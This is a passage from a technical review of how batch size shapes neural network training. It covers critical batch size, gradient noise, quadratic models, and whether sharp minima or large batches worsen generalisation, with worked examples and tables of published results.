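S is the number of steps and E the number of examples needed to reach a chosen result. S_min is the number of steps that an enormous batch would need, and E_min is the number of examples that a very small batch would need. The critical batch size, B_crit, is E_min/S_min, which in this theory equals the noise scale averaged over the run. If S_min is 10,000 and B_crit is 1,000, then E_min is 10 million:

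| Batch size | Steps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110,000 | 11 million |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 million |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 110 million |

If the critical batch size is 1,000, increasing the batch size from 100 to 1,000 makes training 5.5 times as fast on ideal hardware and uses 1.8 times as much computation. Increasing it again to 10,000 makes training only another 1.8 times as fast and uses 5.5 times as much computation. At the critical batch size, training needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples.

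*OpenGNS* (2026) sets the critical batch size lower, at the point where the overhead exceeds 20%. If overhead is measured against very small batches, that point is a fifth of B_crit on this curve, or 200 in the example. Published critical batch sizes can therefore differ severalfold because of the definition alone.

The noise scale usually grows during training, so a fixed batch size is too large early on or too small later. McCandlish and colleagues calculated that the batch should grow with the square root of the noise scale, but that the gain would often be small. For a network that read house numbers, they predicted an improvement of around 4%. The benefit they observed was larger than predicted in some cases, but still modest. Growing the batch would help more if the noise scale changed more. If the noise scale were 100 for half of the noiseless steps and 10,000 for the other half, then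 by their formula a run with a growing batch could finish with 1.77 times the minimum steps and examples, compared with twice the minimum for a fixed batch.

### The measurements of 2018

McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on image classifiers, networks that generate images or text, and agents that play video games. They tuned a constant learning rate for each batch size, found the critical batch size by fitting the trade-off curve, and compared it with the simple noise scale from one well-tuned run. These are some of their results:

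| Task | Critical batch size | Average simple noise scale |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, classifier | 200 images | 900 |
| House numbers, classifier | 500 images | 4,000 |
| CIFAR-10, classifier | 900 images | 2,000 |
| ImageNet, classifier | 15,000 images | 30,000 |
| House numbers, autoencoder | 40 images | 2 |
| LM1B news sentences, LSTM | 100,000 tokens | 150,000 |
| Dota 2, one player against one | 3,000,000 frames | 300,000 |

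The simple noise scale was 20 times lower than the critical batch size for an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it, and eight times higher for the house-number classifier. It is too imprecise to choose between batches of 500 and 4,000 images. But it ranks the tasks in the table in almost the same order as their critical batch sizes, which range from 40 to 3 million. McCandlish and colleagues measured the full noise scale only for the house-number classifier, where it gave a somewhat better estimate.

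Harder tasks should have larger noise scales because their examples have less in common. The noise scale should also rise during training, since the true gradient shrinks as the loss approaches a minimum while the noise stays roughly constant. For the LSTM, the critical batch size rose from 700 tokens at the start of training to 100,000. A critical batch size therefore applies to a particular level of performance as well as to a particular network and task.

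A larger model should not have a larger noise scale just because of its size, because both parts of the ratio are sums over all the weights. In 2018 experiments, LSTMs of different sizes had about the same noise scale at the same loss. *OpenGNS* found the same in 2026 for vision, language and diffusion models of different widths. If the pattern holds, researchers can estimate a large model's noise scale by measuring a small model's.

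The learning rate also affects the measured noise scale. When McCandlish and colleagues cut the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16, the noise scale rose by about the same factor, and it returned to roughly its old value when they restored the ratio. With less noise in the updates, the weights settle closer to a minimum, where the true gradient is smaller. A learning rate that is much too low will therefore make larger batches look more useful than they are.

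### Noise-dominated and curvature-dominated training

The calculation so far covers only one step, but the learning rate η must also keep training stable over many steps. In a bowl-shaped loss, along a direction with curvature h, a noiseless step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh. This distance shrinks only if η is below 2/h, so the most sharply curved direction, with curvature λ, limits the learning rate to below 2/λ.

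Suppose the largest curvature is 100 and the smallest is 0.1, which caps the learning rate at 0.02. At a learning rate of 0.01, the distance to the minimum in the flattest direction shrinks by 0.1% per step, so it takes about 700 steps to halve, however large the batch is.

Smith and colleagues call training curvature-dominated when this ceiling determines the best learning rate, and noise-dominated when gradient noise does. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, tuning the learning rate at each batch size. Up to a batch size of about 512, the best rate rose in proportion to batch size and test accuracy stayed level. Above that, the best rate for plain SGD stayed constant and accuracy fell. Because the number of epochs was fixed, larger batches also meant fewer updates. The theory predicts a fall in accuracy under these conditions, so the result does not show that large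 batches generalise worse.

Researchers found that the switch between the curvature-limited and noise-limited regimes was often very sharp. A single run can also pass through both, typically limited by curvature early on and by noise later.

Noise can also make training unstable, because each batch has its own curvature as well as its own slope. For one form of linear regression, *Asymptotic Risk of Learning-Rate Schedules for Least-Squares Regression with Discretely Distributed Features* (2026) gives the condition

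η < 2B / [T + C(B − 1)]

T is the sum of the curvatures in all directions, and C plays the role of λ. If T is 100 and C is 1, the limit is 0.02 for a batch of 1, 0.18 for 10, 1.0 for 100 and 1.8 for 1,000, and it can never exceed 2. The limit rises almost in proportion to the batch size at first and then levels off, like the best learning rate in the calculation by McCandlish and colleagues.

Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, found both kinds of limit in a language model with 150 million weights. They trained it with Adam on batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long. At several points in training, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation, multiplied the learning rate and batch size by factors from ¼ to 4, and recorded which combinations made training diverge. With batches of 1 and 64, divergence depended on the ratio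 of learning rate to batch size, so halving the batch size had about the same effect on stability as doubling the learning rate. With batches of 1,024, it depended mainly on the learning rate. The normal learning rate was never more than twice the stable one.

To get these results, Meterez and colleagues had to freeze Adam's rescaling and discard the 1% of sequences with the most extreme curvature. Without that filter, nearly every combination diverged after a single large spike. The experiment is good evidence for the two regimes in this model, but it does not give the exact limits for ordinary training.

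### Why momentum needs large batches

Zhang and colleagues used a noisy quadratic model to predict how other optimisers respond to batch size. The loss is a bowl with a fixed curvature h in each direction, and the gradient noise in that direction has variance c/B. If a direction contributes ℓ₀ to the loss at the start, its average contribution after t steps of plain SGD is

(1 − ηh)^(2t) · ℓ₀ + [1 − (1 − ηh)^(2t)] · ηc / [2B(2 − ηh)]

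The part with ℓ₀ is the remaining initial error, which shrinks with every step. The other part rises towards a noise floor, the level at which noise stops further progress. Training can reach a target loss only if the floor is below it. With small batches, a low target therefore requires a low learning rate. Doubling the batch halves the floor, so the learning rate can double and training takes half as many steps. With large batches the floor is already low, and the ceiling of 2/λ limits the learning rate instead.

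In their simulations, Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 directions with curvatures 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, a noise variance equal to the curvature in each direction, and a target loss of 0.01. At low learning rates, the floors add up to about 2.4η/B, so to reach the target, the learning rate η can be at most about 0.004 × B. This limit reaches the ceiling of 2 at a batch size of roughly 500, beyond which larger batches should help little. In this model, no method can reach the target on average with fewer than 500,000 examples.

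Momentum adds up past gradients, so at low learning rates it has nearly the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 1/(1 − m), where m is the momentum coefficient. With m = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.01, training goes about as fast as plain SGD at 0.1 and has about the same noise floor. Plain SGD could use the higher rate, so momentum has no advantage with small batches.

Even with large batches, plain SGD becomes unstable above a certain learning rate. Momentum allows a higher effective rate because the gradients in sharply curved directions keep changing sign and partly cancel. In the noisy quadratic model with a momentum coefficient of m = 0.9, the highest stable effective rate is 19 times that of plain SGD. Training at that rate raises the noise floor, and a large batch is needed to lower it again.

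Methods such as K-FAC and, more roughly, Adam reduce the differences in curvature by taking longer steps in flat directions. In Zhang's simulations, the largest curvature was 10,000 times the smallest. Dividing each direction's gradient by the square root of its curvature reduces that ratio to 100, so training can progress much faster in the flattest directions. The longer steps also amplify noise, so these methods help most with large batches. But in the simulations, this rescaling still saved a small, constant share of the steps at very small batch sizes, whereas momentum needs large batches to speed up training.

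Averaging the weights over recent steps lowers the critical batch size. It reduces the noise floor without slowing training, so small batches need fewer steps, but it becomes redundant with large batches. A low critical batch size is therefore not necessarily a disadvantage.

Tests on real networks mostly agreed with the model. The best learning rate for plain SGD levelled off at about the batch size where momentum started to help, and averaging saved steps mainly with small batches. One result for a 32-layer ResNet fitted less well. The differences between optimisers became much smaller when Zhang and colleagues counted the steps needed to reach a target training accuracy instead of a target validation accuracy.

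### Weak points in the derivation

McCandlish and colleagues refer to the "many unfounded assumptions" in their derivation. It uses the learning rate that is best for the next step alone, and it leaves out terms above second order in the loss.

One of their experiments shows that the single-step picture cannot be literally right. They trained an LSTM with Adam and an image classifier with SGD, and searched along the direction of each update for the step length that would lower the loss most. The actual updates settled at about twice that length. A step that long would not lower a quadratic loss at all, yet both networks kept learning. When they used the best length at every step, the loss fell quickly for a few steps, but then the best length became too small for much progress.

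They suggest that the weights bounce back and forth in the sharply curved directions, which largely determine the result of such a search. Slow progress in flatter directions can continue while this happens. The formula for one step is therefore a poor guide to absolute progress. The best support for the trade-off curve is that it fits most of the measured step counts well.

Lee, Torr and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Effects of Data Parallelism and Sparsity on Neural Network Training*, derived a similar curve without assuming a quadratic loss. They started from a known bound on SGD. In the simplest case, the average squared length of the gradient over K steps is at most

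ηCβ/B + Δ/(ηK)

Here C limits how fast the gradient can change, β measures the noise of a single example, and Δ is twice the difference between the initial loss and its lowest possible value. Setting this expression equal to a target ε and solving for K gives

K = Δ / (ηε − η²Cβ/B) ≈ Δ/(ηε) + ΔCβ/(ε²B)

The formula derived by Lee and colleagues has the form c₂ + c₁/B, like the steps formula of McCandlish and colleagues. Lee and colleagues conclude that the effect of batch size has now been verified theoretically, but their derivation does not support so strong a claim. It treats a worst-case bound as exact, and its approximation is valid only when ηCβ/B is much smaller than ε. Perfect scaling requires the 1/B term to dominate, which happens only when ηCβ/B is much larger than ε. The approximation therefore fails in the range where the formula is meant to explain perfect scaling.

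Choosing a new learning rate for each batch size avoids this problem. The bound gives the fewest steps when η = εB/(2Cβ). K is then 4ΔCβ/(ε²B), which halves whenever the batch doubles, until η reaches 1/C, the highest rate for which the bound holds. As the batch grows further, K levels off towards ΔC/ε. The bound therefore gives the same two regimes, although it still concerns the worst case and measures progress by the gradient instead of the test error.

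### Quadratic models of language models

Meterez and colleagues also tested how long a quadratic approximation can replace the true loss in training. They saved their language model after every tenth of training, built a quadratic approximation of the loss around the saved weights, and trained on this approximation for the next tenth. They checked how long the resulting fall in the true loss stayed within 10% of the fall in normal training.

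A quadratic approximation started 90% of the way through training held for between 8.4% and 10% of the whole run, depending on the batch size. Started at the halfway point, it held for at most 1.9%, and at the 10% point, for at most 0.3%. So the approximation works well late in training but barely at all early on. The learning rate also fell during the run, and small late steps keep the weights near the point where the approximation is accurate. With a constant learning rate and averaged weights, the approximation tracked training very poorly. The tests covered one model size, one architecture and one optimiser.

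The learning-rate schedule can also change the shape of the trade-off curve. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* considers a common schedule that holds the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it at the end. It reports that the usual formula does not apply during the constant phase, and proposes one in which the number of examples needed falls to a minimum and then rises again as the batch gets smaller. Very small batches would then waste both steps and data. A possible reason, based on the noisy quadratic model, is that a small batch has a high noise floor if the learning rate stays high.

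Quadratic models fitted to data can still predict results well. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, extended Zhang's model to include network size. Their formula predicts a language model's test loss from its size, the batch size and the number of updates. It predicted runs that used up to 1,000 times as much computation as the runs it was fitted to, and did better than the standard formula, which has no separate term for batch size. For small batches it needed a correction for layer normalisation, which in effect lowers the learning rate as the weights grow. Because its constants come from fitting real training runs, its accuracy supports the general form of the model more than the details of the mechanism.

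### Training loss and test loss

The theory of McCandlish and colleagues describes how quickly training lowers the loss. Zhang's model assumes fresh examples at every step, which rules out overfitting. Neither covers the possibility that gradient noise leads to weights that do better on new data.

In a preliminary check on three small image datasets, McCandlish and colleagues counted the steps needed to reach a given test result instead of a training result. The trade-off curves and critical batch sizes generally changed little. At the very end of training, however, the critical batch size for the test loss dipped slightly on all three datasets, so large batches became a little less efficient at improving the test loss. The researchers did not establish the cause.

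## Whether sharpness explains the difference in test accuracy

Keskar and colleagues attributed the lower test accuracy of large-batch models to sharp minima, but their experiments showed only that these models had both sharper minima and lower accuracy. Other researchers have since questioned whether sharpness causes poor accuracy, and whether the usual measures of sharpness are meaningful.

### Why flatness might matter

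Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that a network in a flat minimum needs less precise weights, so it has a shorter description and should do better on new data. PAC-Bayes bounds turn a similar idea into a limit on test error. They apply to a random cloud of weights around the trained ones. With N training examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

average test error ≤ average training error + √[(KL + ln(N/δ)) / (2(N − 1))]

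KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the cloud is from the prior, a distribution of weights chosen before seeing the data. In a flat minimum the cloud can be wide without raising the training error, and a wide cloud is usually closer to a broad prior. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a KL of 20,000 guarantees that test error is at most 45 percentage points above training error. If a flatter minimum allows a KL of 5,000, that limit falls to 22 points.

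However, a network with a smaller upper limit on its error can still have a higher error. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, point out that some quantities in generalisation bounds typically correlate with test performance in the wrong direction. The bound can also be too loose to be useful. Balsubramani (2026), in *Exact information accounting for SGD methods*, calculated the bound for an image network with 1.47 million weights and 50,000 training images, using a prior that is equally broad in every direction. The bound drops below 100% error only if the loss is almost equally curved in all directions, with the arithmetic mean of the inverse curvatures less than 15% above their geometric mean. If half of the inverse curvatures were 1 and half were 10, the arithmetic mean would be 74% above the geometric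 mean.

### The rescaling objection

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling all the weights that lead into such a unit doubles its output, and halving the weights that lead out of it cancels the change, so the network still computes the same function. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues used this symmetry in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) to show that any such network has equivalents with arbitrarily sharp minima.

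A model with two weights is enough to see the problem. Suppose it multiplies its input by w₁w₂ and should output 1 when the input is 1. The loss is

L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)²

Every pair of weights with w₁w₂ = 1 is a minimum. The second derivatives there are w₂² for the first weight, w₁² for the second and 1 for the mixed term, so the Hessian has eigenvalues 0 and w₁² + w₂². The top eigenvalue is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Both minima give the same function, so they do equally well on any test data. But raising w₂ by 0.01 increases the loss to 0.00005 at (1, 1) and to 0.005 at (10, 0.1), a hundred times as much.

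Keskar and colleagues let larger weights move further in their sharpness search, which reduces the discrepancy but does not remove it. By their measure, with ε = 0.001, the minimum at (10, 0.1) is still about nine times as sharp as the one at (1, 1).

The objection refutes the claim that a sharp minimum must do badly on new data. It also exposes a gap in the PAC-Bayes argument because, as *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) explains, expressing the weights in different units changes flatness but not KL divergence.

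Sharpness might still be a good guide for comparing networks that training produces, if training keeps their layers reasonably balanced. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, consider the rescaled networks unnatural and doubt that SGD would reach them. But the scale of the weights can affect comparisons between trained networks too. When Balsubramani rescaled a trained network without changing its outputs, one Hessian measure of flatness changed by up to 99 units. The same measure varied by 241 units across 12 networks trained with several optimisers.

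### Measures that rescaling does not change

One solution is to limit each weight's change in proportion to its size. Kwon and colleagues introduced adaptive sharpness in 2021, defining it as the largest rise in the loss when the change δᵢ to each weight wᵢ satisfies |δᵢ| ≤ ρ|wᵢ|. In the two-weight example with ρ = 0.01, the loss rises most when both weights increase by 1%. Their product becomes 1.0201 and the loss becomes 0.0002, whichever minimum the weights start from.

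Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of a classifier's outputs. Once the classifier gets every training example right, multiplying its outputs by a growing constant drives both the sharpness and the cross-entropy (the usual loss for classifiers) towards zero without changing its answers. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also tested a version that first normalises the outputs.

Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, compare the curvature of the loss with how strongly the model's predictions respond to each change in the weights:

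S = tr(G⁻¹H)

H is the Hessian, and G is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how the predicted probabilities respond to small changes in the weights. Expressing the weights in different units changes G and H by the same factors, which cancel. But G has no inverse when some change to the weights leaves every prediction the same, as rescaling a ReLU network does. Ahmed and colleagues assume in their proofs that the inverse exists. In their experiments, they use only the diagonal of G, with a small constant added, and acknowledge that this version is only approximately unaffected by rescaling.

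They report that S tracks test performance better than ordinary sharpness for small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also predict that S is proportional to η/B, and say their measurements agree. At a fixed learning rate, small batches would then give sharper solutions by this measure, which is the opposite of what Keskar and colleagues found with their own measure.

*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* presents local entropy, which reflects how much of the space around a solution has low loss, as an answer to the rescaling problem. But if the size of the neighbourhood is fixed, local entropy also depends on how the weights are scaled. In the two-weight example, the strip of low loss is about seven times narrower at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1).

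*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) notes that sharpness measures that pass the rescaling test can still differ in how well they track test results. It proposes a measure based on Rényi entropy, which describes how evenly a set of values is spread, and reports that this measure correlates strongly with generalisation.

### How invariant sharpness does in large tests

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on several hundred networks. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on how often the sharper network in a pair has the higher test error. The correlation is 1 if this is true of every pair, −1 if it is true of none, and 0.30 if it is true of about 65% of pairs.

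| Models | What differed between them | Correlation of sharpness with test error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Augmentation, weight decay, dropout and other settings | Near zero or negative |
| 72 versions of the image model CLIP, all but one fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, number of epochs and other settings | No useful prediction on ImageNet; negative on altered or unusual images |
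| 50 BERT models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another | Random seed only | At most 0.04 |
| ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, augmentation and use of a method that reduces sharpness | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the version of the measure |
| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | The same | As low as −0.68 |

The ImageNet transformers had test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, a wide enough range to test whether sharpness predicts error. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the team trained 200 networks of each kind and kept only those with at most 1% training error, so incomplete training is unlikely to explain the differences in test error. They tried 12 definitions of sharpness. Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation, sharper models tended to have higher test error, but this did not hold when all the ResNets were compared together.

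Sharpness did track the learning rate, with higher rates giving flatter models. When higher rates also improved test accuracy, flatness appeared to help. But in fine-tuning CLIP, higher rates damaged features the model had learned from a much larger data set, and the flatter models did worse on unusual images.

Andriushchenko and colleagues did not vary batch size in their CIFAR-10 experiments, but they point out that batch size, learning rate and momentum all affect the strength of SGD noise. Earlier studies that varied these settings and found a correlation may therefore have been measuring one underlying trend several times.

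They also studied a simple model in which each coefficient is a product of two weights, as in the two-weight example. With suitable scaling, average sharpness over random changes equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, while worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute value. A small sum is a good sign when only a few inputs matter, and a small maximum is a good sign when many inputs matter about equally, so no single definition of sharpness is right for every data set.

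Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with another geometric measure in language models. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, they trained 108 small models and measured the effective rank of the final weight matrix, which is roughly the number of directions the matrix uses. Larger batches consistently raised the effective rank but did not reliably improve performance.

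### The edge of stability

Sharpness is closely linked to learning rate because, in full-batch training, sharpness (the top eigenvalue of the Hessian) rises to a stability limit of about 2/η, where η is the learning rate. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that the loss then fluctuates but keeps falling in the long run, while sharpness stays near 2/η. If the learning rate is then lowered, sharpness immediately starts rising again until it reaches the new, higher limit.

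Sharpness therefore affects training even when it doesn't affect predictions. With a learning rate of 0.1, the sharpness limit is 20, so in the two-weight example gradient descent could settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1).

*SGD at the Edge of Stability* explains why small batches settle below the limit. Let x be the displacement of the weights along the sharpest direction, and y the amount by which sharpness exceeds 2/η. Near the limit,

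xₜ₊₁ = −(1 + ηyₜ)xₜ − ηζₜ

average change in y per step = η(α − ½βx²)

Here ζ is the gradient noise along the sharpest direction, α is the tendency of ordinary descent to increase sharpness, and β is the strength of an opposing effect. When y is positive, the weights swing further across the valley each time. Because the curvature varies across the landscape, wide swings push the weights towards flatter regions, and y falls.

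The two effects on y balance when x² averages 2α/β. Noise with variance σ² adds η²σ² to the average of x² at every step. To keep that average constant, the swings must shrink slightly on their own, and this requires a negative y. Solving for y gives

sharpness ≈ 2/η − ηβσ²/(4α)

Since σ² falls as 1/B, doubling the batch size should halve the distance between sharpness and the limit above it. A test of this used a fully connected network, 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a learning rate of 0.01, which puts the limit at 200. Sharpness settled at about 191 with a batch size of 50, 207 with 1,000 and 208 with the full batch. The last value is slightly above 200 because the oscillations are not symmetrical. Measured from the full-batch value, the difference shrank somewhat faster than predicted, as B to the power −1.27. The effect was larger in a convolutional network, where sharpness was 131 with a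 batch size of 50 and 202 with the full batch.

In the fully connected network, increasing the batch size from 50 to 1,000 raised sharpness by only 9%, whereas halving the learning rate would double the limit on sharpness to 400. This mechanism involves only the training loss, so we cannot tell from it whether the flatter solutions do better on new data.

### Changing sharpness directly

If sharp minima cause poor test accuracy, reducing sharpness should improve it. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced a practical way to do this. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) tries to minimise the highest loss within a distance ρ of the weights:

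minimise over w: max L(w + ε), where ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

SAM approximates the maximum because finding it exactly at every step would be too slow. It computes the gradient, moves a distance ρ uphill along it, computes a second gradient there, and uses that one to update the original weights. At the minimum of a quadratic loss, the exact maximum is L(w) + ½ρ²λ, where λ is the top eigenvalue. With ρ = 0.05, the second term is 0.0025 at (1, 1) in the two-weight example and 0.125 at (10, 0.1), so SAM's objective differs between minima that compute the same function.

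Foret and colleagues reported that sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) improved test results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and several fine-tuning tasks. This is the best practical evidence that flatness helps generalisation, but SAM does more than choose a flatter final minimum. *SAM operates far from home* (2023) found that SAM can act throughout training, far from any minimum. In full-batch training, SAM lowers the level at which sharpness settles. With smaller batches, its effect is stronger and no longer depends on the Hessian alone.

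Kaur and colleagues tested whether lower sharpness and better accuracy really go together. Their main experiments used VGG-11 without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, with batches of 100 and 5,000, and trained every network to 99% training accuracy. They changed one or two settings at a time and measured the top eigenvalue and the test accuracy:

| Change | Top eigenvalue | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
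| Higher learning rate, batch of 100 | Fell | Rose |
| Higher learning rate, batch of 5,000 | Fell | Levelled off |
| Larger batch and learning rate in the same proportion, small batches | Fell | About the same |
| Larger ρ in SAM, batch of 100 | Fell | Rose |
| Larger ρ in SAM, batch of 5,000 | Fell | No better, sometimes slightly worse |
| Very strong dropout (fully connected network, Fashion MNIST) | Fell | Fell |
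| Adding batch normalisation | Usually about the same | Rose at high learning rates, fell at low ones |

In the experiment that raised batch size and learning rate in proportion, a batch of 500 with a learning rate of 0.025 gave a flatter solution than a batch of 100 with a rate of 0.005, at about the same test accuracy. A larger batch can therefore give a flatter solution, and accuracy need not rise or fall with sharpness. Some small-batch models were also much more accurate than large-batch models with similar top eigenvalues.

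The results with batches of 5,000 depend on the network. Kaur and colleagues found that a higher learning rate and SAM each improved large-batch accuracy when the network used batch normalisation, although the SAM result comes from one run per setting. Dropout is a crude test, because very strong dropout can damage learning in ways unrelated to sharpness. The experiments show that lowering the top eigenvalue is not enough to improve accuracy, but they do not prove that it never helps. Kaur and colleagues add that other measures of sharpness, such as the sum of the eigenvalues, might behave differently.

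Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Flatland*, drove sharpness as low as it could go by training image classifiers on the full batch with the largest step sizes that still allowed training to converge. With squared error and K classes, they proved that sharpness cannot fall below 2/K, which is 0.2 for ten classes. A network can reach this minimum without learning useful features. Some runs reached it early and got stuck there at saddle points. Limiting the step size to less than K kept the weights in slightly sharper regions and turned failed runs into successful ones.

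### Sharpness across batch sizes, seeds and optimisers

Balsubramani's study compares sharpness with the train–test gap, measured as test loss minus training loss. For two image networks on CIFAR-10, both were higher with large batches:

| Network | Batch size | Top eigenvalue | Train–test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 32 | 94 | 0.229 |
| ResNet-20 | 8,192 | 613 | 0.399 |
| Wide ResNet | 128 | 9.3 | 0.180 |
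| Wide ResNet | 8,192 | 19.0 | 0.306 |

The curvature of the cross-entropy loss shrinks as the loss approaches zero, so a model can look flatter because it fits the training data more tightly. This is unlikely to explain the Wide ResNet result, because training losses were similar at the different batch sizes, typically within about 12%.

When batch size stayed fixed and only the random seed changed, sharpness and the train–test gap were no longer correlated across 20 ResNet-20 models. But the gap hardly varied between these models, with a standard deviation of only 2.5% of its mean. With 20 models, there is also only about an 80% chance of detecting even a fairly strong correlation of 0.6, so a weaker one could easily have gone unnoticed.

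Across optimisers, the relationship reversed. Lion, which updates each weight using only the sign of a running average of gradients, gave by far the flattest Wide ResNets, with average top eigenvalues of 0.6 to 1.7, compared with 9 to 103 for SGD with momentum and Adam. Yet Lion had the widest train–test gap, at 0.52 to 0.58, compared with 0.18 to 0.32 for the other two. The reversal depends on Lion, since eight of the nine correlations had the expected sign without it. Lion also had the lowest training loss, which would make its solutions look flatter for the reason above.

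Balsubramani also tried measures that rescaling cannot change, based on the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs. In ResNet-20 models trained with three versions of SGD, the correlation between these measures and the gap was about 0.5 to 0.6 with batches of 32 and −0.60 to −0.76 with batches of 8,192. However, the runs with batches of 8,192 were far from fitting their training data.

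The relationship between sharpness and generalisation also depends on whether generalisation is measured by the train–test gap or by test error. In another ResNet-20 comparison, plain SGD gave the sharpest models, much sharper than those from SGD with momentum. These models had the smallest train–test gap but the highest test error, at 11.5% compared with about 9.1% for SGD with momentum. Lion had a much wider gap than Adam, but its test error was no higher.

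Across batch sizes, sharpness correlates with the train–test gap, so under a given training recipe it can indicate which models were trained with large batches and are likely to have a wider gap. The correlation does not show that sharpness causes the gap. Anything else that rises or falls steadily with batch size, such as the number of updates per epoch, will correlate with the gap just as well. The noisier gradients of small batches could make solutions flatter and separately improve test accuracy.

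To isolate the effect of sharpness, an experiment would have to change it while keeping the batch size, learning rate and number of updates fixed. Varying ρ in SAM comes closest, though it also changes the path that training takes. When Kaur and colleagues varied ρ in large-batch networks without batch normalisation, the solutions became flatter but no more accurate.

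## Whether a gap remains after equal steps and full tuning

Even if sharpness is not the cause, large batches might still do worse on new data in a fair comparison. To rule out other explanations, researchers must use the same number of updates at every batch size, so that the large-batch model is not undertrained. They must also search for the best learning rate at each size, and use ghost batch normalisation to keep the loss function the same across sizes. Finally, the large-batch model must do worse on test data despite reaching a lower training loss. If its training loss were higher, poor optimisation could explain the result.

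Recent experiments do not always meet these conditions. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) reports test accuracy 2.25 percentage points lower with batches of 2,048 than with batches of 32, although both models fitted every training example. But the learning rate was set in proportion to the batch size, and a search might have found a better one. Full-batch training reached 32.71% test accuracy, compared with 85.52% for batches of 32, but it also failed to fit the training data, so that result mainly shows failed optimisation.

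### The equal-steps experiment

Smith and colleagues ran a test in 2020 that meets all four conditions. They trained a 16-layer Wide-ResNet, an image network with unusually wide layers, on CIFAR-10 for 9,765 updates at every batch size. They used SGD with momentum, held the learning rate constant for half of training and then halved it every 488 updates. For each batch size they tried a range of learning rates, trained 15 models at each rate and averaged the results of the best 12. Batch normalisation always used groups of 64 images.

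| Batch size | Epochs | Test accuracy | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50 | 93.5% | 0.232 |
| 1,024 | 200 | 94.5% | 0.107 |
| 2,048 | 400 | 94.9% | 0.058 |
| 4,096 | 800 | 94.7% | 0.025 |
| 8,192 | 1,600 | 94.6% | 0.017 |
| 16,384 | 3,200 | 92.5% | 0.019 |
| 32,768 | 6,400 | 89.9% | 0.039 |

Accuracy hardly changed between batch sizes of 2,048 and 8,192, then fell by 2.1 points at 16,384 and by another 2.6 at 32,768. The standard deviation between runs was at most 0.7 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for these drops. The models trained with the two largest batches still had lower training losses than those trained with batches of 2,048.

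Larger batches also made more passes through the same images, which could cause overfitting regardless of gradient noise. Smith and colleagues checked this at a batch size of 16,384 and found that shorter runs were no more accurate. The experiment is therefore good evidence that gradient noise can help a model do better on new data. However, they tuned only the learning rate and kept the momentum coefficient and weight penalty fixed. A stronger weight penalty, for example, might have suited the largest batches better.

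### Results for other models

Smith and colleagues repeated the test on five other combinations of network and data. The table compares the best batch size for each with the largest batch that reached a lower training loss. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the next word. Lower is better for both perplexity and the autoencoder's error.

| Network and data | Updates | Best batch size | Test result | Larger batch size | Test result |
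|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 9,765 | 2,048 | 94.9% | 32,768 | 89.9% |
| The same without batch normalisation | 156,250 | 128 | 94.6% | 2,048 | 93.0% |
| Larger Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 9,765 | 2,048 | 80.2% | 8,192 | 78.1% |
| The same without batch normalisation | 156,250 | 128 | 79.4% | 1,024 | 76.0% |
| LSTM, Penn Treebank text | 16,560 | 64 | perplexity 81.7 | 256 | perplexity 92.2 |
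| Autoencoder, MNIST | 156,250 | 64 | error 2.91 | 1,024 | error 2.96 |

The larger batch did worse every time, but the autoencoder's error rose by less than 2%.

The LSTM result is weaker evidence than it looks. Its 16,560 updates amount to 40 epochs with batches of 64, but 160 epochs with batches of 256. In a separate experiment with batches of 64, the LSTM's test perplexity began to rise when training lasted longer than 56 epochs, so the extra epochs could explain much of the difference. The CIFAR-10 network without batch normalisation has the same problem. With batches of 64, its test accuracy began to fall beyond 400 epochs, and the run with batches of 2,048 lasted 6,400 epochs. With batch normalisation, accuracy levelled off after 800 epochs and did not fall, so that network provides the cleanest evidence.

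ResNet-50 showed no clear drop in ImageNet accuracy as batch size grew. Trained with momentum, it reached 77.0% at a batch size of 256 and 76.8% at 4,096. But each figure comes from a single 90-epoch run, and a batch size of 4,096 may be too small for an effect to appear.

### Temperature and the cap on the learning rate

Smith and colleagues explain the drop using the temperature, T = η/B. At low learning rates, runs with the same temperature pick up the same amount of noise per epoch, whatever their batch sizes. With momentum, the effective learning rate η/(1 − m) replaces η.

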